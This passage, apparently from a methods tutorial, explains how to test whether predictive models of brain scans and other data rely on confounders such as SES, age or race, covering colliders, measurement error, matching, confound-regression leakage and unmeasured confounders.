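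Adjusting for a mediator is still reasonable when the question is whether a scan adds anything to information that is cheaper to collect. The COVID-19 researchers matched on symptoms for this reason. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, point out that whether a variable is a confound always depends on the research question. Researchers predicting schizophrenia from brain scans may treat substance abuse as a confounder, and vice versa.

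### Adjusting for a collider

ability → admission to a selective school ← family wealth

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose ability and wealth are unrelated among 400 applicants to a school, with 100 in each combination of high or low ability and high or low wealth. The school admits everyone who is able, wealthy or both. Of the 300 pupils it admits, all 100 from poorer families are able, but only 100 of the 200 from wealthy families are.

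A model that detects only wealth can now predict ability. If it ranks poorer pupils above wealthy ones, its AUC is 0.75 within the school but would be 0.50 among all the applicants. A careful researcher might stratify by school to remove a confounder, but doing so would create this false signal.

Regression has the same effect. If two unrelated variables each correlate with a third at 0.5, adjusting for the third gives them a partial correlation of (0 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.33.

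Taking part in a study may be a collider, so researchers can condition on one without adjusting for anything. In the British COVID-19 study, both infection and symptoms affected who took part, which strengthened the link between them.

Socioeconomic status is unlikely to be a collider in studies of young children, since a nine-year-old's test performance hardly affects where the family lives. Adults' income is riskier to adjust for, because ability and health can both affect it.

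### A noisy measure of the confounder

predictions ← true SES → target
true SES → measured SES

Suppose a model's predictions and its target each correlate with true SES at 0.5 and are related only through it. They then correlate with each other at 0.25, and adjusting for true SES would reduce this to zero. But the researchers have only an SES measure with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance reflects real differences in SES and the rest is random error.

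The measure correlates with true SES at √0.7 = 0.84, and so with both the predictions and the target at 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. The partial correlation is

(0.25 − 0.42²) / (1 − 0.42²) = (0.25 − 0.175) / (1 − 0.175) = 0.09

More than a third of the false correlation, 0.09, remains. A reliability of 0.9 would leave 0.03, and a reliability of 0.5 would leave 0.14. Collecting more data does not remove the leftover correlation. In a sample of 4,600 children, the standard error would be about 0.015, so a correlation of 0.09 would be highly significant.

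Matching has the same weakness. If researchers match people from a rich group and a poor group on a measure of SES with a reliability of 0.7 within each group, the matched people still differ in true SES by about 30% of the original gap, on average. This happens because a high score in the poor group is more likely to be partly due to error than the same score in the rich group.

If researchers know a measure's reliability, they can correct the correlations before adjusting. But this correction accounts only for random error, not for the family circumstances that a neighbourhood index misses, so combining several measures is better.

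### Small and narrow groups

A model can do worse within a group even if it uses no shortcut. One reason is that the people in the group differ less from one another. If the target's standard deviation in the group is u times its value in the whole sample, a correlation of r becomes

r_group = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r = 0.40 and u = 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.21, although the relationship between the predictions and the target has not changed.

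The other reason is sample size, which also made the results within each racial group in the Philadelphia cohort hard to interpret.

To address both problems, researchers can draw a random comparison group from the whole sample, matched to the stratum in size and spread of target scores, and train and test a second model on it. If accuracy falls to 0.21 in both groups, the fall is not evidence of a shortcut. If it falls to 0.05 in the stratum but only to 0.21 in the comparison group, the confounder probably matters. The team that trained IQ models only on children from wealthy neighbourhoods used this kind of control.

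Matching can narrow the range of the outcome too. *Confounds in neuroimaging* (2022) discusses models that predict strength from brain scans, where sex is a confounder. Pairing men and women of equal strength removes the link between strength and sex, but it discards many of the strongest and weakest people, leaving a smaller training sample concentrated in the middle of the range.

### Matching that makes the test easier

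Matched evaluation may leave only hard cases, as the hip-fracture and COVID-19 studies showed, but it can also leave easy ones. Snoek and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 217 people while trying to control for brain size. Men have larger brains on average, so accuracy should have fallen once brain size no longer predicted sex. But accuracy did not fall when the researchers selected a subsample in which sex and brain size were uncorrelated.

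The 2019 journal version of *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* used simulations to explain this result and found that the selection tended to discard people whom the model would have classified wrongly or with difficulty. Among the people who remained, the brain features correlated with sex more strongly than in the full sample.

Chyzhyk and colleagues describe another risk when the target and the confounder are very closely related. Few subsets of the data then remove that association, so a program meant to draw a new matched test set each time may keep choosing the same people. Repeating the test would make the results look stable without providing new evidence. They recommend drawing several test sets and checking how many people the sets have in common.

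### Confound regression fitted on all the data

Many studies use cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds. Researchers train a model on all but one fold, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Confound regression belongs inside this loop, with its weights estimated only on the training folds.

Fitting the confound adjustment on all the data is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data influences training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Leakage often makes a model look too good, but Snoek and colleagues found that in this case it can make accuracy worse than chance.

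In an extreme case, the confounder identifies the two classes of the target perfectly. If it is regressed out using all the data, every feature then averages exactly zero in both classes. If class A averages 0.1 on a feature in the training data, which contain 80% of its members, the 20% in the test set must average −0.4. A model that learns to label high values as A will therefore tend to mislabel people in the test set.

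Accuracy returned to a plausible level above chance when Snoek and colleagues moved confound regression inside the cross-validation folds. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2021) compared regression inside and outside the folds for predicting sex from functional connectivity, with brain size and age as confounders. Both procedures removed the confounders' linear effects, but regression inside the folds gave a better estimate of accuracy on new data.

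### Traces that nonlinear models can use

Snoek and colleagues concluded that, of the methods they tested, only regressing out confounders within each cross-validation fold appeared to control for them properly. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can still fail with nonlinear models, because the regression can add information about the confounder to the features instead of removing it.

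Suppose a feature equals 1 for 60% of people with depression and 50% of people without it, and 0 for everyone else. It barely distinguishes the groups. Confound regression subtracts each group's average, so the values become 0.4 and −0.6 for people with depression, and 0.5 and −0.5 for people without it. Both groups now average zero, so a linear model can no longer use the feature to tell them apart. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of thresholds, can identify everyone with depression.

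To see how bad the problem could get, Hamdan and colleagues used the target itself as the confounder. Regressing it out of the features should leave nothing to predict. But on data about which bank customers would open a savings deposit, a decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled each feature between customers, which destroyed any real information, the AUC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it. Across ten benchmark datasets, removing the target improved the predictions of decision trees on eight, and those of neural networks and random forests (which combine many trees) on seven. The predictions of linear models got worse, as expected when the target is removed.

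Real confounders are weaker than the target, but they can also leak into the features when they are removed. The 2022 preprint of *Confound-leakage* describes a model that used 6,016 speech features to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls in a sample of 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and depression raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Depression was the main source of the leakage. With only depression removed, the model reached an AUC of 0.84 even on shuffled features, which contained no information about anyone's speech.

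That figure makes sense because depression scores correlated with ADHD at 0.61. If the scores follow a bell curve in each group, they would predict ADHD on their own with an AUC of about 0.86. The model had apparently recovered nearly all the information the researchers were trying to remove.

A rise in accuracy after confound regression is therefore a warning sign of leakage, but not proof, because removing a confounder can also uncover a signal it had masked. In a less clear-cut case, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) used speech features to predict performance on a cognitive test, and its models did slightly better with sex, age and education removed. The researchers attributed this to leakage because they had many features and the confounders were strongly correlated with the target. But the difference was small, and shuffling the features would have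 been a more direct check for leakage.

Even shuffling can miss leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the feature and the target were related only through the confounder, yet the regression raised the variance explained from 29% to 42%. Ordinary shuffling did not detect the leakage because it also broke the link between the feature and the confounder. Shuffling within each confounder group did detect it. The researchers know of no test that can rule out leakage.

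The ridge regressions in the brain-scan studies are linear, so this kind of leakage is unlikely to have affected them. Nonlinear models can also recover information that a linear method failed to remove, as a small neural network did with age in the retinal photographs.

### Removing the confounder from the inputs or the target

Researchers can subtract a confounder from the inputs, the target or both. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* (2020) describes three options for the inputs (no correction, correction on all the data, or correction inside the cross-validation folds) and two for the target. The six combinations can give different results for the same model.

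Suppose that a linear model's predictions correlate with the target at 0.5 and with SES at 0.8, and that the target correlates with SES at 0.5. Removing SES from the target in the test data leaves a correlation of 0.12 between the predictions and the target. If the model's weights are fixed, removing SES from the inputs is equivalent to removing it from the predictions, and leaves 0.17. Removing it from both the target and the inputs leaves 0.19, the partial correlation. The first correlation is the lowest because the predictions still vary with SES, which is no longer related to the target. Marek and colleagues corrected the inputs in one of their analyses of children's IQ and the target in the other, so the two drops in accuracy are not strictly comparable.

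Correcting the target for SES during training means the model gains little by detecting SES. It also takes only one regression, while correcting the inputs takes one for each feature. However, the model then predicts whether a child scores higher or lower than other children of the same SES, which is useful for research but not for finding children with low scores.

In either case, a straight line may not fit. If an extra $10,000 a year matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, linear regression removes only part of the effect of income. A curve or a more flexible model can remove more of it, but Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that an overly flexible method also fits chance patterns and removes real signal.

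Adding a confounder to a predictive model's inputs does not control for it, although it would in an ordinary regression that estimates the effect of one variable. A predictive model is judged by its accuracy, and as Snoek and colleagues point out, giving it the confounder usually makes it more accurate.

### Unmeasured confounders

scan ← unrecorded circumstances → target

Researchers cannot stratify by, adjust for or match on a variable they have not recorded, but they can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. For example, brain connectivity and IQ still correlated at 0.23 after adjustment for SES. By the product rule, a confounder that explained this would have to correlate at about 0.48 with both the adjusted predictions and IQ, or more strongly with one and less with the other. IQ correlates with family income at only 0.34, so a single missing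 variable would not easily explain the result, but several together might.

Comparing siblings removes the unrecorded confounders that siblings share, but only randomisation deals with the rest.

### Whether to adjust for race

*Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* lists ethnicity among its "basic confounds", alongside head motion and the position of the scanner bed. But Marek and colleagues warn against "blindly" controlling for race in brain studies, especially when the other variables differ by race. Their warning extends the National Academies' advice on genetics to brain imaging.

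One reason to adjust for race is that it carries information about circumstances that a dataset may not record, such as school quality, discrimination and medical care. In the Philadelphia cohort, comparing people of the same race exposed a probable shortcut that grouping them by their mothers' education did not.

Adjusting for race cannot show which of the circumstances associated with race matters, and can remove real signal, such as any traces of unequal schooling in brain scans or of heavy work in knee X-rays. Treating race as a nuisance variable, like head motion, may also encourage readers to think of it as a property of the body.

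Adjusting for SES first does not isolate an effect of race either. Suppose race correlates with true SES at 0.4, true SES correlates with test scores at 0.5, and race is related to the scores only through SES. If the SES measure has a reliability of 0.7, race will still have a partial correlation of 0.07 with the scores after adjustment. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of race itself, but it arises only because the measure misses part of SES.

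Routinely adjusting for race is therefore a poor default, but so is ignoring race, because a shortcut through race could then go unnoticed. It is better to measure the suspected circumstances directly, adjust for those that are not mediators or colliders, and report how well the model predicts within each racial group. Testing within groups can reveal a shortcut without assuming that race is its cause.

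### What each test assumes

| Test | Question it answers | Main assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the target from the confounder alone | Does the model beat the shortcut? | The records capture the confounder well | A noisy record makes the model look better than it is |
| Product rule | How accurate would a model be if it detected only the confounder? | Predictions and target are unrelated among people with the same value of the confounder | A poor estimate of how well the model detects the confounder |
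| Stratified analysis | Does the model work among people who share the confounder? | Each group is uniform, large and varied enough | Broad groups leave confounding, and small or narrow ones hide real signal |
| Confound regression | Does any signal remain without the confounder? | The confounder has a linear effect and is not a mediator or collider | Lost signal, leftover confounding or leakage |
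| Matched evaluation | Does the model work when the confounder cannot help? | The matching covers every important confounder | Missing variables, or an unusually easy or hard sample |
| Training on a restricted group | Does the model need the confounder to vary in order to learn? | A comparison group has the same size and range of target scores | Mistaking a lack of data for a shortcut |
| Comparing siblings | Does the model work within families? | Siblings share the important confounders | Differences between siblings, or measurement error |
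| Predicting an implausible target | Can a shortcut alone produce this accuracy? | Both targets are linked to the confounders about equally strongly | Treating a warning as a measure of the shortcut's size |
| Testing in another place | Does the model still work elsewhere? | The confounder and target are related differently there | The same shortcut works in both places |
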